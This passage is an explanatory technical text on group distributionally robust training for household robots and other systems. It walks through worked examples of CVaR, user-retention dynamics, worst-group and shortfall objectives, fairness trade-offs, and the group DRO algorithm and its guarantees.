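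Each shopper in the same data belonged to two groups, one based on taste (niche, diverse or popular) and one based on length of browsing history. The group DRO method that Acharya and colleagues used allows only one group per person, so they tried each grouping separately. Shoppers with niche tastes benefited more when the method protected the history groups (scoring 0.224) than when it protected the taste groups (0.216). They scored 0.212 with ordinary training.

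The restriction to one group per person comes from the training method, and worst-group performance can be measured without it. A developer can compute the loss for Ana's mix and for Ben's mix and take the larger one, even though both ask for all three tasks.

### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Sometimes the developer has no labels because nobody recorded the lighting, or because owners won't disclose personal details. One option is to train on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst-off share of cases. Suppose ten requests have these losses:

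0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.5

The average loss is 0.4. The CVaR for the worst-off 20% is 1.2, the mean of the two largest losses. With a share of 100%, it would equal the average loss, and with 10%, it would equal the single largest loss.

CVaR bounds the average loss of any large enough group, even one the developer has never identified. Any group that makes up at least 20% of the cases has an average loss of at most 1.2, because no set of two or more of these ten cases has a higher average than the worst two. The developer has to choose the share in advance, and the bound doesn't cover groups smaller than that share.

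In the experiment with overlapping groups, CVaR scored 0.228 for niche shoppers, higher than either version of group DRO, and had the best overall score. Acharya and colleagues recommend it over methods that need labels. But they chose each method's settings by its overall score, which may not be the best way to protect the worst group, and online shopping is very different from robotics.

### When badly served users leave

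An unlabelled group can also shrink because its members give up on the product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a developer who repeatedly retrains a model on data from its current users. In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next as follows:

users next round = users now × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

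Here Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of users who stay, and bₖ is the number who join. The fraction who stay falls as the loss rises.

One of their examples has two groups and a model that outputs a single number, θ. Group A wants θ to be 1, group B wants it to be −1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the value their group wants. The fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), and equal numbers join each group.

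1. With equal groups, the average objective gives θ = 0. Both groups have a loss of 1 and keep 37% of their users.
2. If chance gives A 55% of the users, θ moves to 0.1. A's loss falls to 0.81 and B's rises to 1.21, so A keeps 44% of its users and B keeps 30%.
3. The next training data contain relatively more of A, and θ moves further toward 1. Near the point of balance, A's lead in users grows by about 10% per round.
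4. Eventually θ is close to 1. B's loss is then almost 4, and only about 2% of its users stay each round.

Neither group was a minority at the start. In general, this instability arises when improving the model for one group harms another enough, given how sensitive users are to the loss. Hashimoto and colleagues assume unlimited data in this analysis, so the gap widens only because the groups need different values of θ. A robot developer who relied on owners' data would also lose examples of Ben's chores when he left. How quickly owners leave presumably depends on the contract, since an owner who pays monthly can leave more easily than one who has paid $20,000.

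Their remedy doesn't require group labels. It trains against the worst reweighting of the data within a limit. Write w for how many times as common a case is after reweighting as before. The method considers every reweighting for which the average of (w − 1)², taken over the original data, is at most r. This average is called the chi-square divergence. To cover every group with at least a share α of the users, the developer sets

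r = (1/α − 1)²

For α = 10%, r is 81. In a group that makes up at least 10% of the population, a case can be at most ten times as common as in the whole population, so (w − 1)² is at most 81. The group's own data are therefore among the permitted reweightings, and the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the group's loss.

In practice, training picks a threshold η and minimises the average of (loss − η)², ignoring cases with losses below η. This is closely related to CVaR but puts more emphasis on the very worst cases. With a threshold of 0.5 in the list of ten losses, only 0.9 and 1.5 count, and each training update gives the larger loss 2.5 times the weight of the smaller, whereas CVaR would weight them equally.

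If the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, few enough members of each group leave that its share never falls below α, and the method continues to protect it. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice. Their simulation with two groups of 1,000 users still produced the expected result. Under the average objective, the group that happened to shrink rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the robust method kept accuracy at about 80%.

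They also tested the method with people, using an autocomplete system for tweets. The training data came from 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained models with both the average and the robust objective on five mixes, with 10% to 90% African-American English. They then recruited 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of model and dialect. Each person retyped ten tweets with the system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it.

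The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of training and departure. The robust method raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority. If those retention rates held for five rounds and nobody joined, 44% of the minority would remain instead of 17%.

Participants reported the gains in satisfaction themselves, but the study didn't track whether users left over time. Participants also retyped tweets in an assigned dialect, which they didn't necessarily speak. The minority group was even more satisfied than the majority in the end, probably because people valued help with slang more than help with common words. Training loss was an imperfect measure of what participants wanted, as it is of what robots' users want.

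Robust training without labels also can't distinguish a neglected group from bad data. If a demonstrator steers the robot clumsily, the recordings may have high loss because they are poor examples, and the method will put extra weight on imitating them. The guarantee can also be loose. When a group is well served on average but has a few very high losses, training may concentrate on those cases instead of on the group that is doing worst.

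### Acting without knowing the group

A robot may have to deal with a hidden group while it is working. It can't see in advance whether a floor is slippery or a joint has failed, but it can learn from what happens when it moves. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, developed a method for this situation, called a group distributionally robust Markov decision process (GDR-MDP). The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each group of tasks, and updates it after every observation by Bayes' rule:

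new probability of group j = (old probability of j × likelihood of the observation under j) / (the same product summed over all groups)

In one simulation, a lunar lander's left and right engines may be swapped. The agent initially assigns each possibility a 50% probability. If it observes a movement that is four times as likely with swapped engines, it raises the probability of a swap to 80%.

The belief may be wrong, so the agent maximises its return under the worst belief within a fixed distance ξ of the one it holds. Suppose, with invented values, that a bold manoeuvre returns 10 if the engines are swapped and −20 if they aren't, while a cautious one returns 1 either way. With a belief of 80% that the engines are swapped, the bold manoeuvre has an expected return of 4. If ξ is 0.2, the worst permitted belief is 60%, which lowers the expected return to −2, so the agent chooses the cautious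 manoeuvre. Once its belief reaches 99%, the worst permitted belief is 79%, the bold manoeuvre's expected return is 3.7, and the agent chooses it. An agent that always planned for the worst group would never choose the bold manoeuvre.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same ξ, the worst-case return is at least as high when the belief is over groups as when it is over individual tasks. If two groups each contain two equally likely tasks, moving 20 percentage points of belief between the groups changes each task's probability by only 10 points, whereas a belief over tasks lets any one task's probability change by 20. Using groups makes the agent less cautious, but it assumes that the developer knows the proportions of tasks within each group. If those proportions are wrong, the groups are too coarse, like a folding group that mixes towels and shirts.

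They tested the method on the lander, a simulated running robot with a failed joint, and a football game. In all three, it reached a higher average return in training than the version with a belief over individual tasks. Increasing ξ up to 0.2 helped the running robot, but training easily became unstable at 0.25 and above.

On their project page, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) give success rates for four football tasks with 20 attempts each, at two levels of error in the belief updates. We can use these results to compare average and worst-task performance.

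| Training method | Average, low error | Worst task, low error | Average, high error | Worst task, high error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, belief over groups | 94% | 85% | 88% | 65% |
| Robust, belief over tasks | 79% | 55% | 66% | 35% |
| Trained with the true group label | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The agent trained with true labels did worst on average because it had learned to rely on information that was unreliable in the test. The robust method with a belief over groups had the highest average and the highest worst-task rate at both levels of error. At low error, the version with a belief over tasks had a higher average than the agent trained with true labels, but a slightly lower worst-task rate. With only 20 attempts per task, the gap between 65% and 35% could be due to chance, though the difference in averages is less likely to be.

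A clear instruction already specifies a household robot's task, so the robot may gain little from this method. The method could still help with details the instruction leaves out, such as whether "tidy up the shoes" means putting them in the closet or by the front door, if the robot can learn those details from the owner's reactions.

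## Choosing what to optimise

After choosing which groups to protect, a developer needs an objective, a formula that turns a policy's results on all the groups into one score. Which candidate policy scores best can depend on the objective. Suppose a developer has three versions of the household robot's policy and can ship only one. The success rates are invented, and the last row gives the best rate a policy could reach on each task if it had to do only that one.

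| Policy | Fetching | Tidying | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch-first | 95% | 88% | 10% |
| Balanced | 85% | 80% | 35% |
| Fold-first | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| Best achievable | 95% | 90% | 50% |

The training mix is now 70% fetching, 25% tidying and 5% folding, the same as Ana's requests, but Ben still asks for folding 80% of the time.

### Seven objectives and when they fit

The next table uses the same symbols as before for training shares (pᵢ), user shares (qᵢ) and success rates (sᵢ). It also uses sᵢ* for the best achievable success rate and mᵢ for a minimum level that the developer sets. Higher scores are better, except for the shortfall.

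| Objective | Formula | Fetch-first | Balanced | Fold-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the training mix | p₁s₁ + … + pₖsₖ | 89.0 | 81.3 | 58.0 |
| Equal average over tasks | (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k | 64.3 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Average over a known user mix (Ben's) | q₁s₁ + … + qₖsₖ | 26.3 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| Worst-task performance | lowest sᵢ | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Worst shortfall | largest sᵢ* − sᵢ | 40 | 15 | 35 |
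| Minimum levels (80, 75 and 30) | highest average with every sᵢ ≥ mᵢ | fails | 81.3 | fails |
| Worst mix near the expected one | lowest S(q) with q close to p | 63.5 | 66.3 | 53.5 |

The training average fits cases like the parcel depot, where requests match the training mix and only the total matters. The equal average needs no forecast of requests, but it depends on how the developer divides the task list. If fetching cups, books and keys counted as three tasks, Fetch-first would have the higher equal average, 76.6 to 74.0, even though the robots' abilities would be the same.

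Optimising for a known user mix suits a robot built for one customer, or a fleet with long request logs. If there are several known mixes, the developer can maximise the lowest S(q) among them. Worst-task performance is a good objective when the users' mixes are unknown and the tasks are about equally hard. If some tasks are much harder than others, the shortfall is usually a fairer comparison, because a folding rate of 45% is close to the best possible and a fetching rate of 60% is not. Later sections cover two similar measures, the excess loss in imitation learning and the return gap in reinforcement learning.

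Minimum levels are suitable when the developer can say what is good enough, perhaps because a contract specifies it. A drawback is that there may be no policy that meets them all. For example, raising the folding level from 30 to 40 would rule out all three candidates.

The last objective fits a developer who has a rough forecast of requests but doesn't fully trust it. It considers every mix q that satisfies

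½(|q₁ − p₁| + … + |qₖ − pₖ|) ≤ ρ

where ρ is the largest share of requests that may move between tasks. For all three policies, the worst such mix moves requests from fetching to folding. With ρ at 0.3, Balanced therefore scores 81.25 − 0.3 × (85 − 35) = 66.25. Fetch-first wins if ρ is below about 0.22, Balanced wins from there to about 0.66, and Fold-first wins above that. So ρ works as a dial between the training average and the worst task.

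Combining this dial with shortfalls is harder because each mix may have a different best policy, so the best achievable score has to be recalculated for every mix. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that, in its setting, such problems are NP-hard under general convex limits on the mix, which means no fast method for solving them is known.

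### When noise makes one task look worse

Noisy data can also mislead an objective based on absolute loss. In the earlier two-task example, the worst-case objective chooses x = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on each task. Now suppose that the people demonstrating task A vary their movements so much that even a perfect policy has a loss of 0.3 on it. The two losses are equal when

x² + 0.3 = (x − 1)²

which gives x = 0.35 and a loss of about 0.42 on both tasks. Task B's loss has risen from 0.25 to 0.42 only because A's recordings are noisy. With noise of 1 or more, x would drop to 0 and the policy would make no concession to B at all. The shortfall version subtracts the unavoidable 0.3 from A's loss before comparing the tasks, so it stays at x = 0.5. For the average objective the subtraction makes no difference, as Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces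 with Group Robustness*, point out, because it lowers every policy's score by the same amount.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example with two sources of data. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict both with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

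| Prediction | Loss on steady source | Loss on noisy source | Largest loss | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Optimising for the worst case gives 0.6. This lowers the loss by 0.03 on the noisy source, where most of the loss is unavoidable, but raises it by 0.21 on the steady source.

Minimising the largest shortfall can also select a poor model, as an example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. With their small constant set to 0.01, three models have losses on two groups of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4). The best achievable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the models' largest shortfalls are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51. Minimising the largest shortfall selects the second model because its loss on the first group is 0.01 lower than the third's, although the third model would cut the second group's loss by more than half. Minimising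 the absolute worst-case loss selects the third, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. The problem arises because the first model sets a standard on the first group that no model can approach without doing badly on the second.

### Estimating what is achievable

Shortfalls require an estimate of the best achievable performance on each group. Konti and colleagues needed one for medical data in which patients had taken different combinations of tests, so some outcomes were harder to predict than others. They estimated the achievable loss separately for each group:

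1. Split the group's training data into several parts and set one aside.
2. Use the rest to choose among several types of model, by training each type on most of that data and checking it on the remainder.
3. Train the chosen type on all the data except the part set aside, and measure its loss on that part.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the losses.
5. Subtract a safety margin that reflects the uncertainty in the average, and replace a negative result with zero.

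The method keeps one part of the data aside because choosing and scoring a model on the same patients would make the estimate too optimistic. The margin guards against the opposite mistake, where the estimated achievable loss is too high, so the group seems to have little room for improvement and training neglects it. A group measured at 0.42 with a margin of 0.05 would get a reference of 0.37. Small groups get larger margins because their averages are noisier. An error shared by all the groups does no harm, since only the differences between references affect which group looks worst.

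For a robot, the larger danger is probably that the specialist also lacks data and therefore performs badly. If a policy trained on five folding demonstrations succeeds 12% of the time, a shared policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to have almost nothing left to gain. The developer would then conclude that folding is difficult, when it has actually been neglected in training. A safety margin calculated from the specialist's own results won't necessarily fix this, so a developer should also check how well other robots or training methods do on the task.

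The shortfall is also harder to optimise. Zhang, Bai and Tu (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate the achievable losses while training, and errors in these estimates bias the training updates. They prove that the bias stays under control, but the proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks generally don't have.

### The price of robustness

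The "price of robustness" is the average performance given up to raise worst-task performance. Moving from Fetch-first to Balanced raises folding by 25 percentage points and lowers the training average by 7.75, or about 0.3 points for each point gained. Moving from Balanced to Fold-first raises folding by another 10 points and lowers the average by 23.25, or about 2.3 points for each point gained. A developer who compares only Fetch-first and Fold-first would miss that the first 25 points of improvement in folding reduce the average much less per point than the last 10.

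Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, trace this trade-off by finding the model with the lowest average error among those that keep every group's error below a cap γ:

minimise average error, subject to errorᵢ ≤ γ for every group i

They lower γ step by step until no model can meet it. The same method can cap one type of error. On arrest records from Broward County, Florida, they predicted who would reoffend within two years and capped the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged. With a cap of 5% in every group, the overall error was 39%. Lowering the cap to zero raised the error to 44%. A model can always meet a cap of zero by flagging nobody, so the strictest objective can produce a model that identifies no reoffenders.

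Improving worst-case performance sometimes doesn't lower the average. *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience* (Wen, Yi and colleagues, 2022) trained film recommenders on ratings from 138,000 users, grouped by how much they favoured popular films. The score is the share of a user's later film choices that appeared in the top 100 recommendations.

| User group | Average objective | Their group-robust method |
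|---|---|---|
| Mostly popular films | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Mixed tastes | 0.261 | 0.288 |
| Niche films | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| All users | 0.356 | 0.365 |

The worst-served group gained 15%, the best-served lost about 1%, and the overall score went up. On a second dataset, of book reviews, all three groups gained. The overall score could rise because training for the average doesn't necessarily find the model with the best average score for new recommendations. It minimises a loss on past data, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this loss may not match the quality of the recommendations. The effect of robustness on average performance in a real system therefore has to be measured, and it can be an improvement.

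### Is worst-case training too cautious?

A common objection to optimising for the worst case is that the worst case hardly ever happens. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection for robots that meet different physical conditions, such as more or less friction. Optimising for the worst conditions ignores the robot's performance in all the others, including the common ones. Users also differ in how much caution they want.

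Their alternative ranks conditions by how well the policy does in them, with x running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and weights each by

W(x) = (c + 1)(1 − x)ᶜ

where c is a caution parameter. With c = 0, every condition has a weight of 1 and the objective is the plain average. With c = 1, the worst condition has a weight of 2, the middle one 1 and the best one 0. With c = 21, the worst 10% of conditions get 90% of the total weight. As c grows further, the objective approaches worst-case performance. Applied to the tasks in the household example, with the training mix as the forecast, c = 1 picks Fetch-first, while c = 5 and c = 21 pick Balanced.

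You et al. tested their method on six simulated robots, each with one goal and varying physical properties, so the results are about conditions rather than tasks. Two of the older methods in their comparison help test the objection. One was trained for average return and the other, more cautious method for return on the worst few attempts. The cautious method did better in the worst 10% of attempts on five of the six robots. Its average return was lower on three robots and higher on the other three. On a hopping robot, its average return was 27% lower and its return in the worst 10% of attempts was 12% higher, although results varied widely between training runs.

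So caution reduced average performance for only some of the robots. The figures are also noisy. For any one policy, the score with c = 1 can't exceed the plain average, because it gives more weight to bad conditions. Yet one method's published scores on a walking robot are 1,368 with c = 1 and 1,268 for the plain average, so the two must come from different runs or test samples.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues train language models for the user group whose preferences the model fits worst. They concede that this may be overly conservative and lower average performance, and they also explore a compromise with the standard objective. A simple version for the robot would take the mean of the training average and the worst-task rate, which gives 49.5 for Fetch-first, 58.1 for Balanced and 51.5 for Fold-first.

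### One rare task can dictate to everyone

A related complaint is that optimising for the worst task can make a robot fail many common requests to complete a few more rare ones. In the household example, 50 of every 1,000 requests are for folding if requests follow the proportions of the training mix. On average, Fold-first completes 17.5 more of these than Fetch-first but fails about 328 more of the others. An obscure task that somebody once added to the list could have the same effect on every owner.

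A developer who has any evidence about requests can use it to limit ρ or set a modest minimum level for the rare task, even if nobody can guarantee the mix that the total assumes. They can also take the task off the list and tell buyers that the robot doesn't do it, which may be more honest than selling a robot that manages to fold only one shirt in ten.

The conflict also depends on the developer shipping only one policy. If the robot can tell from the instruction which task the owner wants, it could run Fetch-first for fetching and tidying and Fold-first for folding. Its success rates would then be 95% for fetching, 88% for tidying and 45% for folding. This takes more memory, and policies trained entirely separately lose the benefit of shared practice. It also works less well for groups that overlap or that the robot can't identify. Still, a developer should check whether this is possible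 before accepting a 35-point drop in fetching success.

### Making good tasks worse without helping the bad one

Worst-case training can also waste performance. Suppose a fourth policy succeeded at 75% of fetching, 70% of tidying and 45% of folding. It would beat Fold-first on two tasks and equal it on the third, but both policies would have a worst-task performance of 45%, so training based only on the lowest score would not favour the better one. To avoid this, Diana and colleagues first find the lowest achievable worst-group error, then choose the model with the lowest average error among those that achieve it. Training wastes performance in a similar way when it keeps concentrating on a task that has reached its ceiling. The shortfall objective is designed to prevent this.

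Objectives that demand equal performance have a more serious version of the problem. A robot that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at each task meets such an objective perfectly. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for making a better-served group worse off without helping the others. They ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that each narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better group's results. Reports usually give only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell whether anyone gained.

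Diana and colleagues compared minimising the largest group error with requiring equal errors across groups. On the Florida data, minimising the largest error gave errors between 29.5% and about 32.5%. Requiring equal errors gave every group 38% to 39%, so even the worst-served group was better off under the unequal solution. On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, requiring equal errors raised the errors for autumn and winter and changed nothing else. For the same set of models, minimising the largest error can never leave any group worse off than requiring equal errors, because the error that all groups share in an equal solution is at least as high as the minimised largest error.

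Worst-task training therefore isn't levelling down, even though both can lower the success rate of a task the robot does well. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) argues that protecting the worst-off group should increase harm to others only where this is unavoidable. In the household example, Balanced lowers fetching by 10 points and raises folding by 25. The lower fetching rate wouldn't be justified if further training could raise it without reducing folding.

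### How much priority should the worst-served user get?

Suppose nine in ten owners resemble Ana and one in ten resembles Ben. Under Balanced, Ana's success rate is 81% and Ben's is 44.5%. Fold-first raises Ben's rate by three points, to 47.5%, but lowers Ana's by 23 points, to 58%. A developer who considers only the worst-served owner must choose Fold-first.

People usually cite the philosopher John Rawls in support of this rule, known as maximin. He asked what kind of society people would choose if they didn't know their place in it, and argued that inequalities are justified only where they benefit the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin is not a suitable basis for morality. On his view, someone with an equal chance of being any of the owners should want the highest average, which here means Fetch-first. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives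 in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) reports the criticism that rules of this kind ignore everyone except the most disadvantaged.

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe positions in between. Prioritarians count everyone's benefits but give more weight to those that go to people who are worse off. In the example, a prioritarian would choose Balanced if a point of success for Ben counted between about 4 and 70 times as much as a point for Ana. This range is wide enough that people who disagree about the exact weight could still agree on the policy. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and accept inequality above that level. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum levels for machine learning partly because these minimums directly improve results for badly served groups instead of closing a gap.

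Rawls may give this only limited support. His principles apply to the basic structure of society, and *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that using them in a local design decision needs its own justification. A household robot that folds badly mostly just disappoints its buyer. The case for priority is stronger if the badly served owner is disabled and relies on the robot to dress or eat, since a failure then harms that person much more than having to pick up her own keys harms Ana. Success rates don't measure this difference, so the developer has to account for it when setting the minimum levels or choosing the groups.

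Maximin over groups also gives no priority to the worst-off people within a group. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes the objective as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, because each group's score is an average.

Mittelstadt and colleagues defend levelling down in special cases. They suggest that temporarily withholding good performance could force improvement, for instance by delaying a product until it serves a neglected group acceptably. A robot company that postponed its launch until folding worked would make Ana wait for a robot that could already fetch her things. The delay could be justified if it led to better folding, but Ben would gain nothing if the company ran out of money first.

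## Group DRO step by step

A developer can choose among three finished policies by scoring each one, but training has to search among policies with millions of parameters. The worst-group loss is hard to use in that search because it depends on only one group at a time. Suppose the loss is 0.80 for folding and 0.79 for tidying. A training step that considers only folding may raise the tidying loss to 0.85, and the next step, which considers only tidying, may then undo the progress on folding. Group DRO reduces this switching by giving every group a weight and changing the weights gradually.

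### Training as a game

Write L_g(θ) for the loss on group g of a policy with parameters θ, and q_g for the group's weight. The weights can't be negative and they add up to one. With m groups, the objective is

minimise over θ the maximum over q of q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ)

This describes a game between a learner, which changes θ to lower the weighted loss, and an adversary, which changes the weights to raise it. The adversary is a rule for updating the m weights. As with the worst mix of requests, the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the worst group, so the learner is minimising the largest group loss.

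Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this game into a practical way to train large networks. They took the objective from earlier work, including a method that picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, which they found unstable in some settings. Their own method moves the weights a little at a time by repeating four steps:

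1. Measure the current policy's loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is the adversary's step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step, which means changing θ slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss fastest.

Here is one update with invented losses, equal starting weights and η = 1.

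| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 0.2 | 0.333 | 1.221 | 0.407 | 0.24 |
| Tidying | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.649 | 0.550 | 0.32 |
| Folding | 0.8 | 0.333 | 2.226 | 0.742 | 0.44 |

In the next gradient step, folding counts almost twice as much as fetching. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give weights of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54, and after ten updates folding would have 95% of the weight. With η = 0.1, the first update would barely change the weights (0.32, 0.33 and 0.34). Only the differences between losses affect the update, so adding 1 to every loss would produce the same new weights.

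Measuring every group's loss on all its data before each step would be slow, so the version Sagawa and colleagues analyse uses one example at a time. It updates the weight of that example's group, rescales the weights, and multiplies the gradient by the group's weight. Their experiments used small batches of examples, and training took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Robot versions keep the structure of the game but usually replace the plain loss with a shortfall.

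The earlier two-task example, with losses of x² on A and (x − 1)² on B, shows how the two players interact. Group DRO starts at x = 0.1, where ordinary training on the 90/10 mix stopped, with equal weights, η = 1 and a learner step size of 0.1. In the first round, B's weight rises to 0.69 and x moves to 0.22. By the fourth round, x has passed 0.5, which minimizes the worst-case loss, but B's weight has reached 0.86, so x keeps rising to 0.68 before enough weight moves back to A to reverse it. After smaller swings, x settles at 0.5, where both losses are 0.25.

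### What the guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues prove that after T steps the worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable value, on average over the random draws, by at most

2m × √(10(B_Θ²B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

The three constants are upper limits on the size of the parameter vector (B_Θ), the steepness of the loss (B_∇) and the loss itself (B_ℓ). The proof also requires the loss to be convex in θ, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With a convex loss, training can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global minimum. The loss in the two-task example is convex over any limited range of x, but a neural network's loss generally isn't.

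The guarantee applies to the average of θ over all the steps, and the final θ may be worse. In the two-task run, individual values of x reach 0.68, but the average over the first 16 rounds is 0.54.

If all three constants equal 1, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 75,000 steps for 3 groups and about 49 million for 50 groups. Halving the gap takes four times as many steps. These step counts are upper limits, so training may need far fewer.

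Later methods have better guarantees. According to Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, the best of them need a total number of samples proportional to

m log(m) / ε²

to come within ε of the lowest worst-group loss, which is close to the theoretical minimum. That works out at log(m)/ε² per group on average, up to a constant. Going from 3 groups to 50 multiplies the average per group by about 3.6 and the total by about 59.

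Bai and colleagues extend this result to training where the number of available samples varies between rounds, for instance because human annotators have limited time. Their method draws a group according to the current weights and takes one sample from it. If more samples are available, it takes them from other groups at random, which gives the adversary information about groups with little weight. The total number of samples needed is of the same order whether each round supplies one sample or one from every group.

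The proof still assumes that losses are convex and that every sample is a fresh draw from its group. A robot task with five recorded demonstrations soon violates the second assumption. Training can replay the recordings thousands of times, but replays don't count as new samples in the formula.

### Could a fixed mix do the same job?

For convex losses, the group DRO solution also minimises some fixed weighted average of the group losses. At the solution of the game, neither player can gain by moving alone, so the learner's final θ minimises the average loss under the adversary's final weights. In the two-task example the final weights are 50% each, so ordinary training on balanced data would also have reached x = 0.5.

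Balanced data won't always work, though. Suppose the loss on task A is 4x² instead of x². Equal weights now lead to x = 0.2, with a loss of 0.16 on A and 0.64 on B. The lowest worst-case loss is 0.44, at x = 1/3, which requires weights of one third on A and two thirds on B. To calculate those weights, the developer would need to know how steeply both losses change at the solution, and so would have to solve the problem first. Sagawa and colleagues make the same point about weights in general. Group DRO finds the weights during training instead.

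Without convexity, there may be no fixed group weights for which minimising the weighted average loss selects the policy with the best worst case. For example, three policies might have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any fixed weights that sum to 1, its weighted average is 0.6, while one of the other two has an average of 0.5 or less, so minimising the average never selects it. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar counterexample.

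Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, examined how much of the link to data rebalancing holds for neural networks. They proved that every group DRO solution, even one that is only the best in its neighbourhood, is a stationary point of the weighted average loss for some fixed mix, meaning that the average is level there. However, that point can be a maximum. In one of their examples the two losses are, apart from a tiny extra term, tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. The larger loss is lowest at w = 0, where both are 0.76. But the equal-weight average is highest there and falls to 0.12 at w = 2, so ordinary training on balanced data would move away from the robust solution.

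The usual group DRO algorithm would also miss it, because its gradient steps follow a weighted average too. Słowik and Bottou therefore conclude that running the algorithm differs little in practice from training on a well-chosen fixed mix. They expect such hilltops to be rare when training large networks, but this is a guess based on the loss surface shapes researchers have observed during training.

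One version of their algorithm explicitly rebalances the data. It starts with one copy of each group's data, trains for a while, adds another copy of the worst group's data, and repeats. If folding is the worst of three groups twice in a row, its share of the data goes from 1/3 to 1/2 and then to 3/5.

They also prove a converse. If θ is a local minimum for a fixed mix, it is also a local minimum of a version of group DRO that subtracts a constant from each group's loss. For the policy at x = 0.1, the constants are its losses, 0.01 on A and 0.81 on B. A developer who trains on the 90/10 mix in effect accepts a loss of 0.81 on task B. People can disagree about which losses are acceptable, so no training mix is right for every purpose.

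Słowik and Bottou suggest stating the constants openly and setting each one to the loss of a policy trained for that group alone, which gives the shortfall objective. If even these specialist policies perform unacceptably, Słowik and Bottou see no point in using group DRO, since it can't beat the best achievable result on any group. When a group has little data, they recommend adding some from other groups when training its specialist, and choosing the amount that works best on held-out examples.

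### Large networks need stronger regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three classification problems in which a clue usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, which they built from existing photographs, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird against its matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. These clues are like a kitchen scene that leads a robot to fetch a mug regardless of what its owner has asked for.

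Group DRO made little difference at first. Networks trained with either objective classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. When every group's training loss is near zero, the losses barely differ and the gradients are tiny, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect. The networks still failed on new examples from the rare groups, probably because they had memorised the few they had seen.

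The researchers then used stronger regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting its training data so closely. One method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, and they made this penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. Another is early stopping, for which they trained the image networks on only one pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on new examples, with results for the average objective before each arrow and for group DRO after it.

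| Data | Regularisation | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 97.3 → 97.4 | 60.0 → 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 → 96.6 | 21.3 → 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 → 93.2 | 6.7 → 86.0 |
| CelebA | Usual | 94.8 → 94.7 | 41.1 → 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 → 93.5 | 37.8 → 86.7 |
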